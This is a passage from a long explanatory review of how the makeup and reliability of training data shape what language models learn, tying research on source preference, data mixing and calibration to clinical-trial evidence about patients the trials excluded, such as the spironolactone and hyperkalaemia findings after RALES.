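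The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9 percent of comparisons with novels and 60.7 percent of comparisons with social media. The figures for scientific reports were 61.8 and 59.1 percent, and scientific reports and newspapers were about equal. The model gave correctly spelled text a higher probability than text with spelling mistakes in 59.5 percent of comparisons. It also learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports when there were no conflicts. Three other models, two of them Chinese, gave newspapers a higher probability than social media in 57 to 77 percent of comparisons.

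These averages combine very different results for different kinds of fact. Newspapers beat novels in 80.1 percent of comparisons about birth dates but in only 55.0 percent of those about employers. When the researchers reworded the test statements in the style of a novel, the overall figure hardly changed, at 64.8 percent, but the figure for birth dates fell to 57.0 percent and the figure for university subjects rose from 63.7 to 83.5 percent. The general preference for formal text looks fairly stable, but its strength for a particular kind of fact seems to depend heavily on the test's wording.

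Li and colleagues explain the preference with what they call the consistency hypothesis. During pretraining, statements in newspapers tend to agree with what the model encounters elsewhere, while statements in novels often don't. A newspaper style therefore becomes a sign that a statement is likely to fit the rest of the data, and the model learns more from text in that style.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers made up newspapers that the model could not have seen in training. They divided the newspapers into two groups that gave conflicting information about the same people, and each text began by naming the newspaper it came from. For some people, further texts in a neutral style supported one of the two versions. The researchers tested the model on the remaining people, who had no supporting texts. When the neutral texts supported both groups equally, the model favoured neither.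 When they mostly supported the first group, the model also favoured that group's claims about the people it was tested on. It could learn this preference even when the only sign of reliability was whether an issue number was above or below 1,000.

The same method changed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. Fine-tuning on data in which the two had equal support removed the preference, and data in which novels had nine times as much support reversed it. This is good evidence that agreement with other text can create such preferences, but it doesn't show that agreement created the original one during pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that they could not afford an experiment to find out.

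If the hypothesis is right, a source's cleanliness matters mainly because it helps predict whether other sources will agree with it. That would normally help a model learn true things. But pages that all copy one trial also agree with one another, and they add no information about the patients the trial left out.

### When a model ignores a clean source

A model can learn almost nothing from an entirely accurate source if that source makes up too little of its training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies with web text from FineWeb-Edu in varying proportions. A model with 410 million weights could complete almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30 percent or less of the data, but about 80 percent of them when the share was 40 percent. A model with 70 million weights learned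 almost nothing until the share reached about 30 percent.

More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 percent, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero.

They explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model of fixed size can store only so much, and training pushes it to store whatever reduces its total error most. Let *r* be the share of biographies in the mix and *p* the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one more bit about a fact then reduces the average error by *rp*. Spending that bit on web text reduces the error by (1 − *r*)*g*, where *g* is the benefit of one more bit for predicting web text. The biographies are worth storing only if

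*rp* > (1 − *r*)*g*.

Suppose *p* is 10 and *g* is 5, in arbitrary units. At a share of 30 percent, a bit is worth 3.0 if used for biographies and 3.5 if used for web text, so an ideal learner would store no biographies. At 40 percent, the values are 4.0 and 3.0, so it would store biographies first. The change is abrupt because all the biographical facts are equally frequent, so if one is worth storing, the others are too, until the model runs out of space.

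A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, so *g* is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. In the experiments, the lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly proportional to 1/*M*^1.15, where *M* is the model's size. A model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in existing models, using the popularity of Wikipedia articles as a rough guide to how often facts appear online.

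This is more pessimistic than the result of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models recovered most of their losses with longer training, probably because their junk data contained almost nothing a model could learn. Web text contains an enormous amount that a model can learn, so it takes up capacity needed for the cleaner data however long training lasts.

Removing some of the biographies could raise the number of facts the model learned. If half are removed and the rest still fill the same share of the training mix, each remaining fact appears twice as often and may cross the threshold. Training the 410-million-weight model on half of the 1.28 million biographies raised its accuracy from near zero to 37 percent. With real Wikipedia biographies, removing half increased the number of facts learned fourfold, and adding short summaries of the key facts increased it up to 20-fold.

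Real sources contain both common and rare facts, so Gu and colleagues don't expect a source to have a single threshold. A source's share of the data matters less than how often each of its facts appears anywhere in the data. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1 percent of the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, but many other pages repeat its best-known facts.

By the same argument, a model could learn that the blood-pressure drug prevents strokes without learning whom the investigators tested it on. Thousands of pages might state the result, while only the original report and perhaps a few reviews give the eligibility criteria. Larger models should miss fewer such details, since they can learn a fact from fewer mentions.

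### Random errors and consistent ones

Wrong statements are another form of noise. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, each wrong solution contained a randomly chosen error. In another, the wrong solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format, so neither frequency nor style distinguished the correct ones.

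For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have produced and calculated

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(wrong) over all wrong solutions).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have a share of 50 percent. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights had a share of 59.0 percent, a modest preference for the correct solutions. With a consistent false rule, its share was 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when the two solutions were equally long. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast, with shares of about 55 to 57 percent for random errors and 49 to 51 percent for a consistent false rule.

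Models with fewer than 86 million weights had shares below 50 percent even with random errors. Some of this is an artefact, because very small models give a lot of probability to solutions that never appeared in training. Krestnikov therefore can't rule out a weak preference for correct solutions in those models.

One exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. With this rule, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct solutions a share of 55.6 percent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models favour whichever set of answers they can describe more briefly, because a better test did not support it. Whether the model can predict the errors seems to matter more. When a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the share of correct solutions fell to 43 to 45 percent. The correct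 solution was still more probable than the wrong one selected by the digit.

Random errors are thus easier for a model to discount. In most of these experiments, the model did not discount a false claim that followed a consistent rule, and it can favour such a claim when it is more common than the true one. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. "The drug works equally well at every age" is a consistent claim of this kind, whereas reports about frail patients vary. However, the experiments used small models trained on mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

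### Does the measure create the preference?

Krestnikov also objects to the usual way of measuring such preferences, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose half of the training examples give the correct answer and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong ones. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies assigns a probability of 50 percent to the correct answer and 5 percent to each wrong one. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as the wrong one it is compared with, although the model has no preference for correct answers.

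The effect was large in his experiments. With random errors, the 86-million-weight model favoured the correct solution in 87.4 percent of pairs, even though its share against all possible errors was 59.0 percent. In another experiment, using two false rules instead of one raised the proportion of pairs in which the model favoured the correct solution from 47 to 79 percent, while the share against all errors stayed at about 48 percent.

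Li and colleagues also used a pairwise measure, but this objection mostly doesn't apply to them. Each invented person had one birth date in the newspaper texts and another in the novel texts, and each date appeared five times. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the two dates equal probability, so 50 percent is the right baseline. If the model had learned the dates poorly and spread probability over many others, both dates should have lost about the same amount of probability.

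The measure leaves out the size of the preference. A source could win 63.9 percent of comparisons whether the probabilities in each pair were 90 and 10 percent or 51 and 49. The measure also can't show whether the model treats newspapers as more credible or just learns their sentences more easily. The model learned faster from newspapers even when the sources didn't conflict, which suggests that ease of learning plays some part.

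The splitting that Krestnikov describes could matter a lot outside the laboratory, because messy evidence often takes many forms. If 100 web pages report the trial's 10-point drop in blood pressure, and another 100, about older patients, give ten different figures on ten pages each, the trial's figure is ten times as common as any other. A model that can't tell the two sets apart and always gives its most probable answer will always answer 10 points, even though it has learned no more from the trial than from the other pages.

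### From unreliable sources to excluded patients

These experiments varied repetition, style, reliability and the type of error. None was designed to test what happens when a source leaves out a particular kind of person, so applying their results to excluded patients is an inference. Gu and colleagues did drop half of their biographies, but they chose them at random, and one invented person's birth date can't be inferred from another's. A trial of 55-year-olds, by contrast, does contain some information about an 85-year-old, though it is hard to know how much.

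*MAPLE* (2026) comes closer, because it studied questions whose correct answers depend on where the person asking lives. Labelling news articles with their place of origin during pretraining improved performance on these questions modestly but consistently. The paper points out that researchers could use the same design for any characteristic that affects which answers are valid. Medical researchers could label each text with the age and health of the patients it describes, but *MAPLE* tested only geography.

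The inference from these experiments is also weak because most of the conflicts between their sources were about a single fact. Olivia Hamilton, for example, can have only one birth date, so a model that follows the more reliable source will usually be right. But a trial and a frail patient's records can disagree and both be correct, because they describe different people. Discounting the messier source would discard true information about patients the other source doesn't cover.

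*Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that tracks the error on each source and reduces the influence of any source whose error stays unusually high. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to fit clean data before noisy data. In one test with images, four of ten sources had random labels, and the method raised accuracy from 57.5 to 62.7 percent. It assumes that all the sources would describe the same population if they were free of noise. A hospital with mostly frail patients would violate that assumption. Its patients' outcomes may be harder to predict than other people's, so the method could reduce the hospital's influence even if every record were accurate.

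## Whether trial results hold for the patients who were excluded

Applying a trial's result to someone the trial left out is a mistake only if the treatment affects that person differently. Doctors rarely find out whether it does, because they can't run a second trial on the patients they treat. But with one heart-failure drug, so many doctors changed their prescribing at once that researchers could look for the consequences in hospital records.

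### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

In the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in September 1999, the drug spironolactone cut deaths among people with severe heart failure by 30 percent. The drug's main danger is hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood that can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. ACE inhibitors, which heart-failure patients commonly take as well, add to the risk. But RALES excluded people with high potassium or poor kidney function, and *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that severe hyperkalaemia affected only 14 patients (2 percent) on spironolactone and 10 (1 percent) on the placebo.

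*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) linked the prescription and hospital records of more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. It followed those who were taking ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital with heart failure.

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
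| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In 2001 there were 560 more admissions than expected from earlier trends (95 percent interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120). If the drug caused the whole increase, there was one extra admission for about every 13 extra patients taking it.

The Ontario patients were quite unlike those in the RALES trial. Their average age was 78, 13 years above that of the trial participants, and 40 percent had diabetes, according to CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a French commentary for family doctors. *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (Ko, Juurlink and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,502 Ontario patients who left hospital with a prescription for spironolactone. Of these, 18 percent had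 had raised potassium during their stay, and 23 percent went home with potassium supplements as well.

Following the trial's entry rules would not have protected all of these patients. RALES excluded people whose blood contained more than 2.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Only 8 percent of the patients Ko and colleagues studied exceeded that limit, but about 70 percent had at least moderate kidney disease by estimated filtration rate. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a frail person with little muscle can have failing kidneys and a normal creatinine level.

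American doctors also prescribed spironolactone to many patients whom the RALES trial would have excluded. *Adoption of spironolactone therapy for older patients with heart failure* (2005) found that these patients received 30.9 percent of prescriptions after RALES. Doctors gave the drug only somewhat more often to patients who met the trial's criteria (24.1 percent) than to those who didn't (17.4 percent).

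Deaths from all causes did not fall significantly in Ontario, but the drug could still have worked as well there as in the trial. Only about 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking it, so even if it had cut their risk of death by the full 30 percent, deaths in the whole group would have fallen by only about 3.5 percent. A study of this kind could easily miss a fall that small.

Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, repeated the analysis in Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people, and did not find the same harm. Among similar heart-failure patients, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100 between early 1999 and late 2001, but hospitals admitted only two people for hyperkalaemia in the last quarter of 2001, and three in 2007. If about a sixth of Tayside's people were over 65, an increase on Ontario's scale would have meant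 nearly 30 extra admissions a year, so chance is an unlikely explanation even in a small region.

Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. They report about five potassium tests per patient in each half-year, both before and after RALES, so testing kept up as the number of patients doubled. But they didn't measure testing in Ontario, and Tayside and Ontario may differ in other ways. The Tayside data also support the kidney-function limit used in RALES. Of the heart-failure patients in Tayside who developed hyperkalaemia, 76 percent had previously had a creatinine level above 220 µmol/L, almost exactly that limit.

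The danger to excluded patients seems to have been real but partly preventable. Participants in a trial get regular blood tests, so a patient who receives the drug without those tests is getting a different treatment from the one the trial tested.

### Checking the benefit without randomisation

*Association of spironolactone use with all cause mortality in heart failure* (2013) examined whether spironolactone prolongs the lives of ordinary patients by comparing treated and untreated people in an unselected population. The hazard ratio (the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it) was 1.05 (95 percent interval 1.00 to 1.11), compared with 0.70 in the RALES trial. In people with milder heart failure, the drug appeared to do harm, with a ratio of 1.11.

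Doctors had chosen who got the drug, so the researchers adjusted for each patient's propensity score, the probability of treatment predicted from recorded characteristics. In *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013) tested whether that kind of adjustment works. They used British general-practice records to imitate the RALES trial, excluding people with poor kidney function or any of several other conditions, and matched treated with untreated patients by propensity score. They planned to reproduce the trial's result and then extend the analysis to women, older people and people with other illnesses.

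Freemantle and colleagues did not get as far as studying the excluded patients. Even in patients chosen to resemble those in the RALES trial, spironolactone seemed to increase deaths substantially, and the hazard ratio was 6.4 standard errors away from the trial's. Two randomised trials of a related drug, eplerenone, had confirmed the benefit found in RALES, one of them in patients with mild symptoms, so the researchers concluded that their own comparison was at fault. Doctors had probably given spironolactone to patients who looked sicker in ways the records didn't capture, a problem known as confounding by indication.

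Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 of them are visibly sicker and have a 40 percent risk of death without treatment, while the others have a 10 percent risk. A drug cuts everyone's risk by 30 percent, and doctors give it to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. About 24 of the 100 treated patients die (80 × 0.28 + 20 × 0.07), compared with 16 of the 100 untreated ones (20 × 0.40 + 80 × 0.10), so the drug appears to raise the death rate by about half.

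The finding that spironolactone fails in unselected patients could have the same cause. An observational study can provide evidence about excluded patients only if it gives the right answer for patients like those in the trial.

### When the ratios carry over but the balance changes

A treatment can have the same relative effects in two populations and still be worth using in only one of them. In the earlier example, the blood-pressure drug halved the risk of stroke at both ages. Suppose it also raises everyone's risk of a serious fall by 50%.

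| Per 100 people | Healthy 55-year-olds | Patients like the 85-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes without and with the drug | 4 and 2 | 20 and 10 |
| Serious falls without and with the drug | 1 and 1.5 | 30 and 45 |
| Strokes prevented | 2 | 10 |
| Extra falls | 0.5 | 15 |

In the trial population, the drug prevents four strokes for every fall it causes. In the older patients, it prevents two strokes for every three falls it causes. The drug changes each risk by the same proportion in both groups, but the older patients start with 5 times the risk of stroke and 30 times the risk of falling. A doctor advising the 85-year-old needs the trial's risk ratios and also her starting risks, which the trial can't provide.

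More strokes are prevented among patients who start at higher risk, but when benefit is measured in time, the absolute benefit can be smaller for sicker patients. A drug that lengthens survival by half gives ten extra months to someone who would otherwise live twenty months, but only two to someone who would otherwise live four. This matters in advanced cancer, where life expectancy varies widely between patients.

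### Cancer drugs in ordinary patients

*Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (Orcutt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 major cancer trials with the records of patients at about 280 American clinics. It used target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, then imitate it as closely as possible with existing data (*Target trial emulation studies in oncology*).

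The researchers' system, TrialTranslator, first trains a machine-learning model to predict how soon a patient will die after a diagnosis of advanced cancer. The model uses details such as age, weight loss and blood tests. For each trial, the researchers then picked patients who had the right type of cancer and had received one of the treatments compared. They divided these patients into thirds by predicted risk and, within each third, weighted them so that the treatment groups had similar recorded characteristics.

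The table gives the extra months of median survival with the newer treatment for five of the trials. For FLAURA and PALOMA-2, it gives the extra time before the cancer progressed.

| Trial and cancer | Lowest-risk third | Middle third | Highest-risk third | Original trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA, lung | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| KEYNOTE-189, lung | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| PALOMA-2, breast | 10.2 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
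| FIRE-3, colorectal | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| CHAARTED, prostate | −2.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

In all 11 comparisons, the highest-risk third gained less than the trial's participants had, by a median of 5.7 months. The shortfall was 2.3 months for the lowest-risk third. Oncologists often treat three months as the smallest worthwhile gain, and the highest-risk patients gained three months or less in 7 of the 11 comparisons.

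In FLAURA, the newer drug lengthened the median time to progression by about 70 percent in both the lowest-risk and the highest-risk patients, but this meant a gain of seven months for the first group and little more than three for the second. In KEYNOTE-189, the relative gain also fell, from 21 percent to 9 percent. CHAARTED goes against the trend, since the patients with the best outlook seemed to gain nothing.

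Some of the shortfall may come from the method. When Orcutt and colleagues applied the trials' full entry rules, the hazard ratios still showed effects 35 percent weaker on average than in the trials, and only five of the 11 fell within the trial's own margin of error. Confounding by indication could explain this, and so could the choice of trials. All of them had favoured the newer treatment, and trials picked for their success tend to include some lucky results.

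Orcutt and colleagues favour another explanation, that doctors recruit healthier patients than the entry rules require. About 60 percent of the highest-risk patients met all the rules, and restricting the analysis to eligible patients changed the gain in median survival by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons. Three months is a wide margin, though, because the gains are often smaller than that. If this explanation is right, a patient who meets every written rule may differ from the trial's participants nearly as much as one who doesn't.

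### Loosening the entry rules

Trial Pathfinder, a program that Liu, Zou and colleagues published in 2021, produced a more hopeful result. It imitates lung-cancer trials using patient records, then adds and removes entry rules and measures how the hazard ratio changes. Because a rule's effect can depend on which other rules are in force, the program computes a Shapley value, which averages that effect over the possible combinations.

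Suppose a trial has two rules. With neither rule, the hazard ratio is 0.80. With only an age limit it is 0.78, with only a kidney rule it is 0.84, and with both it is 0.80. Adding the age limit lowers the ratio by 0.02 when there is no kidney rule and by 0.04 when there is one, so its Shapley value, the average of these two changes, is −0.03. The kidney rule's value is +0.03. The kidney rule makes the drug look worse and shrinks the trial, so the investigators should consider dropping it.

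The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021) reports that the team used the records of 61,094 patients. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30 percent of the patients who had received the treatments met the trials' criteria. Relaxing the rules as the AI program suggested doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, so the drugs seemed to work at least as well in the broader group. Rules about laboratory results barely affected the hazard ratio.

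But these patients had all received the treatment, so a doctor had already judged them fit enough for it. People too frail to be offered the drug are missing from both the comparison and the trial. An average can also hide harm to a minority of patients, and a hazard ratio for survival doesn't measure nonfatal side effects.

*Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* tried a version of the method on nine trials in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. All nine had found that the newer treatment delayed the disease. In one of the two databases used, five of the nine imitation trials gave hazard ratios above 1, even for patients recorded as eligible. The CASTOR trial, for instance, had a ratio of 0.39, but its imitation gave 1.08.

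When the researchers removed all the entry rules, the ratio got worse in eight of the nine cases, the opposite of what happened in lung cancer. The margins of error were wide, and the researchers counted people with missing test results as eligible, so some of them may not have met the rules. As with spironolactone, though, a method that often fails to reproduce the known result for eligible patients is a poor guide to the results for patients who were excluded.

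### Patients who stayed out of an antibiotic trial

Daitch and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following excluded patients alongside a trial, in the same hospitals and over the same years. The trial, AIDA, compared the antibiotic colistin alone with colistin plus meropenem in severe infections resistant to most other drugs. It randomised 406 patients, and the researchers followed 295 others with the same kinds of infection who did not enter the trial.

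After 14 days, treatment had failed in 82 percent of patients outside the trial and 75.5 percent of those inside it. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, being outside the trial no longer significantly predicted failure. The odds ratio was 1.34, with a 95 percent interval from 0.82 to 2.20, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one. Patients outside the trial had also received different care, including shorter courses of colistin.

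Adding meropenem made no significant difference to failure at 14 days in either group, a finding more relevant to whether the result holds for patients outside the trial. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because only 53 of those patients are known to have received both drugs.

These patients also differed from the excluded patients people usually worry about. Of the 295, 62 percent were excluded because of a refusal to take part, and the rest had already taken colistin for more than four days or had been in the trial before. AIDA set no limits on other illnesses or infection severity, and it could enrol patients who were too ill to consent. Daitch and colleagues contrast it with an earlier antibiotic trial that could not enrol people unable to consent who had no legal guardian. The patients left out of that trial were sicker than its participants, and significantly more of them died.

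### Why trials seldom detect a difference

Randomised comparisons within a trial avoid confounding by indication, so an obvious approach is to check whether the older or sicker participants responded differently. Orcutt and colleagues note that these subgroup analyses are usually too small and consider one characteristic at a time, and that researchers rarely state their hypotheses in advance or correct for multiple comparisons.

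A trial large enough to detect a drug's overall effect can easily miss a difference in effect between groups of patients. Suppose a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting the overall effect, and half of its participants have kidney disease. The estimated effect in each half is √2 times as uncertain as the overall estimate, and the estimated difference between the halves is twice as uncertain. If one half benefits three times as much as the other, the two effects differ by as much as the average effect, but the trial has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting that difference. If only a tenth of the participants have kidney disease, the chance falls to about 13 percent, and if the trial excludes such patients, it is zero.

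Most trials are too small to detect differences between subgroups, so they would report "no significant difference between subgroups" whether or not the effect varied. That result doesn't establish that a drug works equally well in everyone. Observational studies are large enough to detect differences, but they also produce false ones, so the frequency of real differences is unknown.

For excluded patients, however, the evidence on harm is less certain than the evidence on benefit. The eplerenone trials give some reason to expect a relative benefit to extend beyond the kind of patient first tested, at least to people with milder disease. But there is also reason to expect harms such as hyperkalaemia in the excluded group, because the kidneys remove potassium and the trial left out people whose kidneys worked poorly. A doctor considering the blood-pressure drug for the 85-year-old could reasonably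 guess that it would lower her risk of stroke by about the same proportion as in the trial, but would have much less reason to trust the trial's short list of side effects. Freemantle and colleagues argue that where clinicians need unbiased answers about older people, women or people with several illnesses, they should demand randomised trials from industry and public funders.

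## How trained models perform, and how sure they are, on people missing from their data

Nobody can check a model's prediction for the frail 85-year-old without records of what happened to patients like her. Such records exist for some other groups, so researchers can run a trained model on people its training data left out and compare its predictions with their outcomes. They need to measure confidence as well as accuracy, because a drop in accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence drops too.

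### Why a network can grow surer far from its data

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Because each unit's response is a straight line with one bend, the whole network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the network keeps applying their formulas however far an input lies from the training data.

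Suppose such a network predicts whether a patient will benefit from the blood-pressure drug, and all its training patients were between 50 and 60. In the outermost region, the score for "benefit" exceeds the score for "no benefit" by *z* = 0.1 × (age − 50), and the network's confidence that the patient will benefit is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). That confidence is 62 percent for a 55-year-old and 97 percent for an 85-year-old, even though no one in the training data was over 60.

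In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that this is typical. Making the input ever larger in almost any direction eventually pushes the confidence in some category towards 100 percent. The proof requires only that no two categories have identical slopes in the outermost region. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, only delays the problem. With a constant of 2, the network in the example is 85 percent confident at age 85 and would reach 97 percent at 120.

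The theorem doesn't specify how far away an input must be, and age has an upper limit. Pixel brightness is limited too, and Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to pictures. They also trained networks to give low confidence on pictures of random noise, which made the networks less confident on unrelated real pictures too. This training may not help much with the 85-year-old, whose medical record looks far more like a 55-year-old's than like noise.

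### Why a network can fall back on an average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks often behave in nearly the opposite way. They trained networks on eight datasets of pictures and text, then tested them on less familiar material, such as sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved closer to what the researchers call the optimal constant solution, the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each category in the training data.

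This happens because each layer's weights respond most strongly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the network's fixed constants. These constants produced an output close to the optimal constant solution. Exceptions include images deliberately altered to fool a network.

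The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. Hein and colleagues let an input grow without limit, while most of the pictures Kang and colleagues used had unfamiliar content but ordinary pixel values. A patient whose creatinine level is far above any in the training data is probably more like the first case, and one with an unusual combination of ordinary values is probably more like the second.

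Falling back on an average is cautious only if the average is uncertain. In the earlier example, 4 in 100 trial participants would have a stroke without the drug, compared with 20 in 100 patients like the 85-year-old. A network that fell back on the trial's average would be 96 percent confident that she would not have a stroke, when the right figure is 80 percent. Excluding people at high risk would have made the network's default answer more confident and less accurate for patients like her.

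Developers can choose a safer default, such as declining to answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 80 percent, so a network that has fallen back on its average will decline unless one category makes up more than 80 percent of the training data. This safeguard would fail for strokes in the trial, where 96 percent of people had none, because the network would predict no stroke instead of declining.

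Checking whether several networks disagree won't always expose an unfamiliar case, because they may all make the same mistake. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested groups of networks on an artificial wave pattern, far from their training data. The correct rule would have settled 56.3 percent of the questions, but the networks were confidently wrong on those.

### Languages with little training text

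Researchers can test this on a large scale by asking language models the same question in a language with abundant training text and in one with little. Speakers of the second language are scarce in the data, though not absent. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models in 14 languages. The models choose from a list of options, such as whether a message is harmful, and assign each option a probability, which other software then acts on. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

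The last column of the table shows what happens when a company accepts only answers above a confidence cutoff. The company sets the cutoff so that 95 percent of the accepted answers in English are right.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
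| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

The error rate among accepted answers therefore doubled in Tamil, from 5 to 10 percent. With 500 labelled examples in each language, the researchers could set new cutoffs that brought accuracy back to about 95 percent, but only 60 percent of Tamil answers met them, compared with 85 percent in English. Confidence scores also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and changing the cutoff cannot fix that. On reasoning questions, however, confidence fell as much as accuracy did.

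The questions have the same answers in every language, so a real difference between populations can't explain these errors. The size of the loss depended heavily on the underlying model. The eight systems built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. This suggests that the difference comes from how developers trained the underlying models, but the study can't separate the effect of the amount of Tamil text from that of its quality. Models also did better on a language model's translations than on human translations of the same questions, so the average loss is probably an underestimate.

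Some of the unreliability in a model's confidence may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from their language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared English with 16 African languages. On one set of exam questions, confidence separated right from wrong answers about as poorly in English as in the African languages once the English questions were matched to be equally hard for the model. The paper warns that this matching can also hide a real gap.

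Fine-tuning may add to the problem. According to *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on languages with abundant text raised a model's confidence in other languages without a matching gain in accuracy. This is close to the third claim in the chain, that a model carries its confidence over to people its data covers poorly, but the finding concerns the amount of text, not how clean it was.

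### What a model says about its own confidence

A doctor who asks a chatbot about the blood-pressure drug usually gets words rather than probabilities, and the two can disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gave models difficult ten-choice questions, and they answered only 16 to 29 percent correctly. All the main models tested expressed too much confidence in their written answers. The worst failures came when a model spread its probability over many options but still wrote that it was very confident. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an extreme case in a language model that runs on people's own devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

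Other models' stated confidence is more informative. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence was off by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, but a simple correction fitted to earlier answers cut the error to about 3 points or less. Fitting the correction requires questions with known answers, though, and those may not exist for an excluded group.

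A model can be well calibrated overall but overconfident on a small set of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found a model that was generally slightly underconfident, stating about 75 to 85 percent confidence on cases it always got right. When signs of Alzheimer's disease conflicted with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials but still 72.8 percent confident. Nine trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they give a reason to check for overconfidence with the 85-year-old, whose illnesses also produce conflicting signs.

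### Genetic scores built on Europeans

A polygenic score predicts a trait or disease from a person's DNA. Researchers compare the genomes of many thousands of people, estimate how strongly each of many common variants is associated with the trait, and add up the estimates for the variants a person carries. Around 86 percent of participants in these studies are of European descent, according to *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*. Of the scoring studies published from 2008 to 2017, 67 percent included only people of European descent, according to *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations*.

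Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, built scores for 84 traits from 371,018 white British volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large research database. They then applied the scores to 36,778 people in Los Angeles. Instead of sorting people into ancestry groups, they measured each person's genetic distance from the British volunteers and estimated the score's accuracy for that person as

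1 − (remaining uncertainty about the genetic value) / (variance of genetic values).

Estimated accuracy fell steadily as distance increased (average correlation −0.95). Even among people of European ancestry, it was 14 percent lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth.

Confidence also fell with distance. In a simulation with known genetic values, the range meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time was 1.8 times as wide for the most distant tenth of people as for the nearest tenth. It contained the true value 82.4 percent of the time for the distant group and 89.7 percent for the near group, so the wider ranges reflected most, but not all, of the added uncertainty. But the simulation assumed that every variant has the same effect in everyone, which may not hold in practice.

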